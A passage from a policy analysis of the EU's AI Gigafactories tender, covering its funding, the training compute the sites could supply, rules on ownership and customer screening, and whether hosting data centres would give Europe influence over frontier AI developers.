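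In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU promised a decision in early 2027. That looks tight for the medium sites now that their bids are not due until February. Winners must open within 18 months of signing the contract, so the first sites should be running in the second half of 2028.

### The EU as a customer

News reports put the whole programme at €30 billion. The EU would contribute up to €5 billion, national governments would at least match that, and the Joint Undertaking hopes for more than €20 billion from private investors. But only about €1 billion is committed so far (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree. A consortium therefore has to plan for a full-size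 site while public funders have promised to pay for only the first phase.

There is also a ceiling. In each phase, the EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. The equipment includes chips, storage, networking and the machines' own cooling, but not the building or the running costs. To receive the full €200 million in the first phase, a large site must spend:

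€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion

That is about €29,000 for each of the 40,000 H100-equivalents it has to install, not far below the H100's launch price. Newer chips provide more computing power per euro, so a consortium that built only the minimum would probably get less than the advertised sum. By the same calculation, the full €1 billion over both phases would be hard to reach, because it would take €5.9 billion of equipment, whereas EuroHPC JU puts the indicative cost of an entire site at €4–5 billion or more.

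Public bodies would be fairly small customers. In the first phase, the EU and its partner governments would together pay a large site at most about €80 million a year. If an hour on an H100-equivalent cost €2.50, that would cover about 3,700 of them running all year, or 9% of the site. About 40% of the public computing time at large sites, and about half at medium sites, is for ready-made AI services rather than training. These include hosted models that a town hall or a small company can use without its own specialists. The consortium has to sell the rest of the site's computing time to other customers, and governance concerns who those customers may be.

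### What a site could train

A full-size large site has a peak speed of 100,000 × 10^15, or 10^20 FLOP/s, with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

For all four sizes in the tender, the results are roughly these:

| H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Most FLOP in nine months |
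|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 19 months | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 40,000 | 7 days | 72 days | 12 months | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 75,000 | 4 days | 39 days | 6 months | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 5 months | 9.5 × 10^26 |

Even the smallest site could train a model above the AI Act's threshold within two weeks of opening. A full-size large site could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months. It could not realistically match the largest run of 2026, which would take it more than a year if the guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is right.

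A full-size large site would also have a computing capacity of almost exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold above which President Biden's revoked executive order required owners to report their clusters. The AI Act sets no such threshold for hardware.

These times assume that one customer has the whole site, which will be rare. With a fifth of a large site, a developer would need about two weeks for 10^25 FLOP and five months for 10^26. Public authorities can ask for an undivided block of chips for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large foundation model, but the operator only has to try its best to provide one.

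The tender also counts H100-equivalents more generously than is usual. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The Joint Undertaking scores each chip in seven number formats, adjusts each score for memory bandwidth and takes a weighted average. The two 4-bit formats make up 22.5% of the weight, and the H100 scores zero on both because it does not support them in hardware. Newer chips support them, so they score higher relative to an H100 than they would perform in a training run that uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

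Google's TPUv7 counts as 3.34 H100s in the tender but only about 2.3 by Epoch AI's method. A consortium could therefore reach the minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 30,000 of these chips, which Epoch AI would count as roughly 69,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 42 days on 69,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 29 days on 100,000. Nvidia's Vera Rubin counts as 7.26 H100s in the tender, so fewer than 14,000 of them, in about 190 racks, would meet the minimum.

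Sites can be larger than the minimum, however. A large site needs 150 megawatts for its computing equipment at full size, unless the bidder can justify less. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, that could power about 177,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Bidders for large sites also keep earning points for size until they reach 200,000. If every consortium built only the minimum, the seven sites together would have 600,000 of the tender's units, or two-fifths of what Colossus 2 has now on Epoch AI's stricter count.

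### Who may run a site

Each consortium needs a coordinator that is incorporated in the EU and controlled from within it. To assess control, officials look at majority ownership, veto rights, board seats, and loans or commercial ties that could give an outsider decisive influence. If a foreign buyer later takes over the coordinator, the Joint Undertaking may have to end the contract.

The coordinator must lead the project in practice. Its own staff, or those of the company that hosts the site, must do the critical work inside the EU, including system administration and recovery after a failure. The consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. To qualify, it needs experience of building and running only one data centre of 5 megawatts, a thirtieth of the power a full-size large site needs.

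Other consortium members can come from a long list of countries that includes the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Taiwan. An American cloud company could therefore own part of a Gigafactory as long as it did not control the coordinator.

The technology will be mostly American at first. All eleven chips in the tender's scoring table come from Nvidia, AMD or Google. EuroHPC JU expects each site to have software under European control within four years of opening, but it only encourages bidders to consider European chips.

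A Public Governance Body oversees each Gigafactory. Its members are the Commission and the governments that fund the site. The consortium needs the body's permission for any substantial change to the site's ownership, finances or purpose. The body also monitors the site's types of user and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it "may suggest" further measures, which is weaker than a power to order them.

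### Who may use it

The operator must screen every request for access. If an agreement with a customer from outside the EU might raise concerns about the Union's security, autonomy or strategic interests, the Public Governance Body has to approve it first.

This is a know-your-customer check with a political veto. It is weak because the specification does not define what counts as a concern. The specification lists no countries and sets no amount of compute above which approval is automatically required, and each bidder designs its own screening. An operator that badly needed customers would therefore have an incentive to find few concerns.

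The American rule of November 2026 is much more exact. If a Gigafactory rented the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China, its American chips would need a licence. This American rule may therefore set the clearest numerical limit on who can use a data centre that European taxpayers support.

Large "anchor customers" get a partial exemption. These are companies, such as the big American cloud providers, whose long contracts make a site financially viable. Their own services can run on the capacity they rent without meeting the rules on data and European control.

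| Condition | Does it cover an anchor customer's capacity? |
|---|---|
| Data stays in the EU, under EU jurisdiction | Not for the services it sells |
| Staff of the coordinator or host run critical operations | Only for the underlying facility |
| Operator screens all users | Yes |
| Public Governance Body approves sensitive access from outside the EU | Yes |

Suppose an American cloud company rents half of a large site and resells it to European hospitals. It can manage the service from the United States. If an American court ordered it to hand over a hospital's files, the legal protections that cover the rest of the site might not protect those files. The company still could not accept any customer it liked, because the screening duty extends to the final user of the chips.

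The second part is stricter and harder to carry out than it first appears. The cloud company knows who its customers are, but the site's operator, which may sell competing services, does not. Either the cloud company gives its customer list to a possible rival, or it screens customers itself and the operator has to trust the result. Bidders have to propose a solution.

The exemption could cover most of a site, because the specification sets no maximum share for anchor customers and requires only a plan, with dates, for widening the customer base. This is commercially sound, since a new data centre without a large tenant may never get its loans. But a site could operate mainly as a European branch of an American cloud company in its first years, with the EU controlling only who is admitted.

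Nor does the scoring do much to reward good screening. A bid without any would break a minimum requirement and fail. Beyond that, screening is one of several items under service quality and security, which has 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the first stage, and the first stage makes up half of the final result:

15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3 points out of 100

A bidder for a large site would gain 5 points by planning for 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. The price of compute time is worth up to 25 points.

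### Training runs, safety tests and model weights

Proponents of compute governance would look for different conditions in such a contract. They would want to know when a customer was training a very large model, whether anyone had tested it, and how well the site protected it from theft.

The tender's minimum requirements and award criteria do not require large training runs to be reported, make access depend on safety tests, or set a specific standard for protecting model weights. Each consortium also accepts a separate model contract when it bids, and the detailed terms of that contract could go further.

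Some of the general conditions would also make model weights harder to steal. An operator needs a certified system for managing information security, or a dated plan to get one, and must encrypt customers' data where appropriate. It must also keep sensitive workloads, such as defence research, apart from the rest. But the level of protection depends on the customer's line of work, not on how dangerous its model is, and anchor customers are responsible for the data in their own part of the site.

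Operators also have to offer "trust" services, including filters for harmful output and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. Customers don't have to use these services, so a developer that brings its own software and rents only the chips can ignore them.

Finally, every Gigafactory project must comply with the AI Act. This adds less than it seems to, because the Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that develop them, wherever they rent their chips. The Act covers these models only if a company puts them on the EU market, so a foreign developer could probably train a model at a Gigafactory and release it only outside the EU without having any duties to the Commission.

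A reporting duty like the one that Sastry and colleagues propose for cloud providers would have been easy to add. An H100 takes about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations at its full 16-bit speed, or 6.9 million at 40% utilisation. An operator could notify the Commission whenever a customer passed the lower figure (or half of it, to allow for 8-bit training). Some of these customers would be running finished models rather than training new ones, which the Commission could check by writing to them.

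Gigafactories have to compete for customers, and a developer might choose a private data centre to avoid extra scrutiny. That is a fair objection to making safety tests a condition of access, because they could delay a project by weeks. Requiring operators to report chip-hours is much less open to this objection, because a developer above the threshold must already give the Commission an estimate of its training compute if it wants to sell the model in Europe. The operator's figures would only let officials check that estimate.

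### Funder and regulator

Larch, the imagined Rotterdam start-up, is the kind of company the Gigafactories are for. If it rents 5,000 H100-equivalents from one and runs them at 40% utilisation, it can train its model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in about 64 days, perhaps at a price that only a publicly supported site could offer. Because training the model will take more than 10^25 FLOP, Larch also comes under the Act's stricter duties. One of these is to protect the hardware the model runs on. That hardware belongs to the Gigafactory, so Larch cannot fully comply without the operator's help.

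The EU would thus help a company to build a model and then treat that model as a possible danger to the public. These roles are compatible, just as governments build motorways and also fine people for speeding on them. The Joint Undertaking wants the sites to support "large-scale frontier AI training", and the Act's stricter duties are meant for frontier models. If the Gigafactories never produced a model with systemic risk, they would therefore have failed at one of their main purposes.

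The Commission's two roles can conflict, because it enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and also sits on the body that oversees each site. If it forced a Gigafactory's biggest customer to withdraw a model, the site might lose income it needed to repay its loans, and a flagship European project would be in trouble. This could affect enforcement even if every official acted in good faith, because officials could see that caution in one office would create problems for another.

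In a similar arrangement, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened its safety work. The EU's position is less extreme because private companies own the sites and the Joint Undertaking runs the tender. Still, model evaluators should not answer to anyone who needs the sites to succeed.

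The conflict could show up first in the argument over the threshold. One full-size large site running continuously could train about 125 models of 10^25 FLOP a year. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the stricter duties would apply only to a customer that used a whole large site for a month, or a good part of it for much longer. France and Germany, which have pushed for a higher threshold, have both agreed to co-fund Gigafactories. There are respectable reasons for raising the threshold, but the governments that decide will also have a financial stake in the companies' success.

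Having both roles could also help the Commission. Most regulators have to rely on a developer's own account of how much compute it used. The Commission will sit on a body that monitors who uses some of Europe's largest clusters, so it is well placed to get the operators' records if it asks for them. Under the current tender, however, that body monitors only the types of user, so the Commission would learn that Larch is a Dutch start-up but not that it has just used about 7.6 million chip-hours.

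There is still time to change this. Four-fifths of the EU's money is uncommitted, and the contracts for the second phase do not exist yet. Procurement law limits how far a buyer can change the terms after choosing a winner, but adding a short reporting clause would be a small change. A law requiring the operator of every large cluster in the EU, publicly funded or not, to report its biggest customers' chip-hours would be better. The reporting rule would then give developers no reason to avoid the Gigafactories, and the Commission would also see runs in Frankfurt.

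## Would large data centres in Europe give it influence over frontier AI?

Supporters of a European buildout argue that if foreign developers came to depend on data centres in Europe, European governments could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the best models or a say in how developers test them. The Gigafactories would be a small part of such a buildout. Under the most ambitious proposals, Europe would host 15% of the world's AI compute within a few years, which would take more than 50 gigawatts of power. The seven Gigafactories would need about 0.9 gigawatts in total, if the medium sites use power in proportion to the large ones.

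### What the builders propose

In August 2026, The Future Society collected the arguments for a large buildout of data centres in Europe from reports and commentary, without taking a side. Some of the expected benefits concern sovereignty, such as economic growth and military security, and others concern the risks of AI. Many of them rest on the assumption that Europe can trade compute that foreign companies want for things that Europe wants.

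RAND Europe, a research institute, put this idea to the Commission in July 2025. In *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Shamir and Negele (2025) argue that Europe cannot make every part of the AI supply chain itself and should aim for "strategic indispensability" by hosting infrastructure that others would find hard to do without. They care more about where a data centre is than who owns it, so one run by an American company would count. Their paper draws only on existing studies.

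They suggest a target of 15% of world AI compute by 2030, partly because the EU produces about 14% of economic output and 18% of computer science publications worldwide. This is an argument about Europe's fair share, and it does not show that 15% would give Europe enough compute to bargain with.

Their criticism of the EU's official target is stronger. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but this target doesn't account for growth elsewhere. If Europe started with 5% of the world's AI compute and tripled its capacity while the world total grew tenfold, its share would fall to 1.5%.

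Foreign companies would come mainly for power and speed, since American developers are running into limits on both at home. But getting permits for a European data centre takes more than 48 months on average. *AI data centres in Europe*, a submission to the Commission by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes "special compute zones" to shorten the wait. An EU regulation would require most member states to set aside at least one zone, with room for data centres and power plants and an initial supply of at least 200 megawatts. Officials would settle the main planning and environmental questions when they chose the zone. A project that met the published conditions would then get its permits within 180 days, or automatically if the authorities missed the deadline. Spain tried a similar rule for renewable energy in 2022, and its permitting times reportedly halved.

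The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* recommends old coal plants as sites for data centres, because the plants' grid connections can often carry 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Under its proposal, smaller countries would have lighter obligations.

Shamir and Negele would set the limit at 120 days and ask developers and data-centre operators for security commitments in return. This is the most practical exchange in the builders' case, because a government controls the permit and can state its conditions before anyone has spent money on the site.

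### From hosting to influence

Bargaining for access to frontier models would work in four steps:

1. European governments offer land, power and quick permits.
2. Foreign companies install chips in Europe and come to rely on them.
3. In return, they guarantee European users access to their best models, or a fixed share of the capacity.
4. The guarantee holds even when the developer or its government would rather cut Europe off.

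Nobody has shown that the third step works, and The Future Society lists it as a subject for further research. The fourth is harder still. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company had to obey. Neither a contract with the EU nor servers in Europe would have changed that, because the order applied to the company wherever its servers were. An access agreement would therefore have to bind the US government as well as the developer.

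Hosting could also give European law more power over developers. The AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer trains for release outside the EU. If the training took place in a data centre near Lyon, a future law could set requirements for the training itself. A French court would have jurisdiction over the premises, staff and records, and inspectors could visit. One site with a frontier training run would be enough for this, so Europe would not need 15% of the world's compute.

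But a developer that disliked European law could train its models in Texas and still sell them in Europe, so rules based on market access, with fines tied to worldwide turnover, will usually give Europe more influence than hosting data centres. Hosting would add most for models that a company trains in Europe but never sells there. Shamir and Negele also concede that American export rules could make it unclear whose law governs the chips.

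European governments could also require operators to screen their customers. This would keep dangerous customers out of European sites, but they could probably find chips elsewhere while Europe has about a twentieth of the world's supply. Screening would also catch only people who rent chips in bulk. The Future Society mentions a study of a terrorist group's use of AI models, but someone who misuses a chatbot is the developer's customer, and the data centre's operator would probably never learn of them.

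### An audit facility with a few hundred chips

Outside auditors often have to test a model as an ordinary user would, by sending it questions and reading the answers. To find serious hidden problems, they need deeper access, such as the ability to examine the model's internal calculations or train it further to see which abilities emerge. Developers routinely refuse this access to protect their trade secrets and model weights.

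A secure audit facility, sometimes called an enclave, could reduce that fear. The developer would load an encrypted copy of the model onto isolated machines. The hardware would produce signed evidence of what software it was running, so the developer could check that none of that software would copy the weights. The auditors would run their tests, and only the agreed results would leave the facility.

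Auditors need to know that they are testing the right model. While a model computes an answer, the machine can record a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers. A checker can later rerun the model that the developer claims to have used and compare the results with the fingerprint. According to The Future Society, combining these fingerprints with hardware evidence already works and adds only about 1% to the computation.

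A secure facility for evaluating models would need tens to low hundreds of chips. Two hundred H100s would have cost about $7 million at their launch price, and a full-size large Gigafactory will have 500 times as much compute as that. The EU could build the facility without waiting for a Gigafactory. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models, and a secure facility would remove developers' best reason for limiting access.

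A large buildout could still help. If a developer already kept its weights in a European data centre, asking it to use a sealed section of the same building would be a smaller request than asking it to transfer them somewhere new. But developers, and the governments that license their exports, will not send weights to a site they consider easy to steal from. The Future Society's *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (2026) recommends that at least one Gigafactory meet the top two of RAND's five security levels, which require defences against the most capable hacking organisations. Those levels should be easier to reach in a room with 200 chips than across a building with 100,000.

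The aims of the buildout therefore need very different amounts of compute:

| Aim | AI compute needed in Europe | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Trade hosting for access to frontier models | A share that developers would struggle to replace | American consent |
| Apply safety rules to training itself | One site that frontier developers use | A new law |
| Screen customers | Any amount, with more effect as Europe's share grows | Clear grounds for refusal |
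| Keep public services running if foreign providers cut them off | Thousands of chips | A model Europe can run itself |
| Let outsiders audit frontier models | Tens to low hundreds of chips | The developer's weights and strong security |

Public money would pay for about 3,700 H100-equivalents at a large Gigafactory, and even that many might be useful for public services. At a few dozen chips per copy, they could run about a hundred copies of a large model. Without a frontier developer's cooperation, it would have to be an open model.

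### Who would use the sites

Many critics doubt that Europe has enough customers for sites of this size. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a study for the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, used public information and Epoch AI's data to map clusters of more than 30,000 AI chips in the United States and Europe. Most of the largest served a frontier developer that either owned the site or had agreed to rent most of it. Sieker then looked for European developers that could be customers on this scale. By October 2025, 36 models were known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. American companies had made 28 of them, Chinese companies six, and the French company Mistral, the only European developer among them, two. Mistral already had a partner for its own large campus near Paris.

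Sieker concludes that the Gigafactories should plan for many smaller customers and offer them technical help as well as chips. Even then, the Gigafactories would compete with specialised cloud companies that are often cheaper, some of them European, such as Nebius and Nscale. Sieker also wanted bidders to show evidence of demand. The tender has since included a request for such evidence, such as letters of intent and signed contracts.

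Smaller customers exist, but they don't necessarily need a Gigafactory. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (interface, 2026) reports ten interviews in Poland, five of them with start-ups in health, space and defence. Seven respondents called the cost of compute an important constraint. None of the start-ups built large language models, and access to a Gigafactory was not among their priorities. Most would probably accept an American cloud provider if its contract required their data to stay in Europe, let them keep their intellectual property and allowed independent audits. Ten interviews in one country are weak evidence, and the public facilities had not yet opened. But the EU hopes to serve companies like these, and they care less about who owns a data centre than its policymakers assume.

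Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, worry that the sites will become "cathedrals in the desert". In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) assessed the locations of 13 of the smaller AI Factories using data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most of the sites lay outside Europe's leading AI centres, and only the Swedish and Finnish sites had electricity prices comparable to those in America and China. Kyosovska and Renda also note that only 13.5% of European companies used AI in 2024.

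CEPS's *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) accepts that researchers can train models remotely, so the locations matter less than they first appear to, and cheap power is a better reason to choose a site than nearby talent. Electricity prices are more worrying because a Gigafactory will use as much power as a medium-sized city. However, the study covered the smaller sites, and the Gigafactories may be built elsewhere.

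CEPS also objects that Europe is copying the wrong kind of AI. It would prefer smaller specialised models, systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and chips that work more like a brain and use less energy. These deserve research money whatever happens to the Gigafactories. But Kyosovska and Renda expected progress in large generative models to level off, and so far it hasn't. If Europe relied on the alternatives, it would still need access to someone else's frontier models.

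*The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) reports on a discussion among four experts in Amsterdam in March 2026. All four thought the business case was weak, and one warned that chips bought early would be out of date before the sites opened. The tender has moved much of that risk to the private consortia, which buy the chips themselves.

The data centres are unlikely to stay empty if they admit American companies, whose demand for compute is enormous. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, fears that American companies will fill them. It cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. It also cites research by the non-profit SOMO, which found that American investors already finance a significant part of the expansion. Public money meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies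 could therefore support sites that depend on them.

Shamir and Negele's strategy, however, depends on American tenants. Europe cannot bargain with a developer that has nothing there, so a site full of Polish start-ups would give it no influence over OpenAI. Its influence over a tenant would depend on which side needs the other more. If OpenAI rented half of a full-size large Gigafactory, it would get 50,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the compute it had at the end of 2025, while the site would get perhaps half its income from OpenAI. The operator would therefore probably be the first to ask the government to back down in a dispute.

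### Whether the bargain would hold

The Future Society expects the largest foreign data centres to have about 50 times the compute of a Gigafactory by 2027–2028, and possibly 200 times by 2030. This is plausible because Colossus 2 already has about 15 times the planned compute of a full-size large Gigafactory, and the compute of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the largest site would have 50 times the compute of a full-size large Gigafactory at the end of 2027 and more than 100 times before the first Gigafactories open in the second half of 2028. The large Gigafactories will also open with as few as 40,000 of their planned 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would make the gap at opening up to two and a half times wider.

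For 2030, Shamir and Negele compare 2 million chips in a leading American cluster with 100,000 in a Gigafactory, which is only a 20-fold gap. But they count chips regardless of speed. If a chip in 2030 does the work of ten H100s, the two estimates agree.

The gap between single sites shows what a Gigafactory could train, but Europe's bargaining power depends more on its share of all the compute that developers can use. Even if quarterly chip shipments stayed at their late-2025 level, the world would have almost 70 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. All seven Gigafactories would together have 220,000 in their first phase, about 0.3% of that total, and less than 1% at full size.

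Private projects could raise Europe's share much more. Sieker's map includes a campus for Mistral planned to reach one gigawatt by 2028, and two sites in eastern France that the cloud company Sesterce hopes to expand to 500,000 H100-equivalents each by 2030. Many of the projects on the map had only been announced.

Suppose Europe did come to host a tenth of a leading developer's compute, and then withdrew it. By the same rough formula that gives China's lag behind the United States, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the developer's progress in training would slip by:

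log(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ log(15) ≈ 0.04 years, or about two weeks

If Europe hosted 30% of the compute, the delay would be about seven weeks. The loss would do more harm in inference, where a tenth less compute means roughly a tenth fewer answers to sell, and more still when chips are scarce everywhere. But many of the customers who lost service might be European. A threat like this would be credible in a serious dispute but too damaging to use in an ordinary one.

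The Future Society's own advice on the Gigafactories would also make foreign developers less likely to depend on them. The organisation wants foreign customers' access to be "curtailable", so that European users keep priority when capacity runs short. That is sensible for a public facility, but a developer that knows it can lose its chips at short notice will use them only for work that can be interrupted.

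#### American chips

If Washington refused to license more chips for Europe, Europe's bargaining position would erode over a few years as the installed ones aged.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a trade to address this dependence. Europe would fit its chips with technology that verifies their location, easing American fears of smuggling to China, and ask for reliable supply in return. The offer would require little of Europe and fits American policy. It would make Europe a more trusted customer, but Washington could still refuse to supply the chips.

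A modest share of the world's data centres is unlikely by itself to protect Europe's access to frontier models, because ASML's monopoly on chipmaking machines did not. The AI industry depends far more on ASML, a Dutch company, than it is ever likely to depend on any data centre, yet the order of June 2026 cut off Dutch users of Anthropic's models along with everyone else outside the United States. Governments also have to be willing to use this kind of leverage, and a threat to withhold ASML's machines would damage Europe's own chip supply.

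#### Twenty-seven governments

The EU would bargain best as a single host, but its member states control planning permission and much of the money. They have already struggled to work together on the Gigafactories. Latvia and Estonia withdrew from a joint bid with Poland, Lithuania and Czechia, according to interface.

The proposals also disagree about where to build. The Centre for Future Generations wants most countries to have a compute zone, which would spread the benefits and the political support. CEPS wants the Gigafactories concentrated where clean power is cheapest. In that case a few countries would hold the bargaining power of all 27, and Washington could offer them a separate deal. This could easily happen, since the AI Diffusion Rule gave ten EU members better terms than the other 17. Some of the most attractive hosts are outside the EU. Shamir and Negele's plan relies on cooperation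 with Norway and the United Kingdom, and OpenAI's planned site in Norway was to have 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as a large Gigafactory.

#### The Gulf as an alternative

Europe's bargaining position also depends on where developers would go if talks failed. The United Arab Emirates and American partners are planning a campus that would start with 500,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and could grow to 2 million, with up to five gigawatts of power. The Gulf states have abundant cheap energy, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would build there.

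The Future Society reports that supporters of a European buildout consider the Gulf a worse place for frontier AI because of its ties to Beijing, its governments' tendency towards surveillance and the risk of war. These are good reasons for the United States to prefer Europe, but so far they have not kept developers out of the Gulf. They could become decisive if Washington refused licences for the region.

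Comparisons of building speed can also overstate how far Europe lags. Shamir and Negele contrast Europe's permit times with the 122 days xAI took to build its first Colossus data centre. But xAI moved into a disused factory that already had most of its permits, as the Centre for Future Generations notes. The gap for a new building is therefore smaller.

A developer will accept European conditions as long as they are less of a burden than going elsewhere. If a European site would be ready six months before the next best one, reporting chip-hours or undergoing a two-week audit would be a small burden by comparison. A condition that could stop a training run altogether would give the developer a much stronger reason to go elsewhere, unless other hosts demanded the same. Hosting could therefore get Europe information and access for auditors long before it got a veto over training runs.

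### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would add

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the act is meant to address Europe's shortage of data centres and its reliance on a few foreign cloud companies. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share of the European cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017.

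The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, an official summary of the bill, lists three main parts:

- faster permits for projects in "data centre acceleration zones", which resemble the special compute zones
- assessments by member states of the risks that foreign cloud services pose to their sovereignty
- a common framework for public bodies that buy cloud services

The bill would also create "Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives" to support large infrastructure and AI development. It is not yet clear how these would fit with the Gigafactories, according to interface.

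The zones could help close the gap in building speed, and public purchasing could bring European cloud companies some of the customers they lack. But these measures concern permits and procurement, not how developers train or test frontier models. If legislators want hosting to give Europe influence over safety, the natural place to start is to make fast permits in the acceleration zones conditional on reports of large customers' chip-hours, strong protection for model weights and space for an audit facility. That would put Shamir and Negele's exchange into law, on the same terms in every member state.

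The bill may not do much for sovereignty either. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a legal analysis written with the University of Amsterdam's Kristina Irion, concludes that the bill's four levels of assurance for cloud services are "likely to preserve the status quo". This is partly because the bill treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security, according to the analysis. A service can be secure against hackers and still belong to a company that has to obey a foreign government.

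Foreign companies have the opposite complaint. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that several European groups support the bill, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Members of the Parliament presented a report on the bill on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). In early December 2026, the Parliament and the member states' governments still had to agree on a text before the bill could become law.

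### Signs that hosting had worked

An access agreement would be the clearest sign that hosting data centres had given Europe influence. It would have to cover a developer's newest models, since older ones are often available to everyone, and commit the US government not to block them. The test would come the next time Washington restricted a model. If European hospitals and companies kept access while users in comparable countries without such an agreement lost it, hosting had probably helped.

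Safety terms in hosting contracts would be easier to obtain but harder to interpret as evidence of European influence. Researchers would need to compare a developer's European contract with those it signs elsewhere, such as in Texas or Abu Dhabi. If only the European contract let outside auditors examine the model's weights, Europe would have gained influence. If all the contracts did, the developer probably allowed audits for its own reasons. These contracts are usually secret, so European governments would have to insist on publishing the safety clauses.

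The most convincing evidence of influence would be a European authority refusing computing power to a developer and standing by its decision. It might turn away a large customer, or halt a training run until the developer fixed a security problem. The developer would complain, and the US government might threaten tariffs, as it did when the Commission enforced its digital competition and platform rules against American companies. If the authority stood firm and the developer fixed the problem, the data centre would have given Europe influence. If the developer moved the run to the Gulf instead, Europe would only have kept the risk out of its own data centre, and it would have lost a customer.
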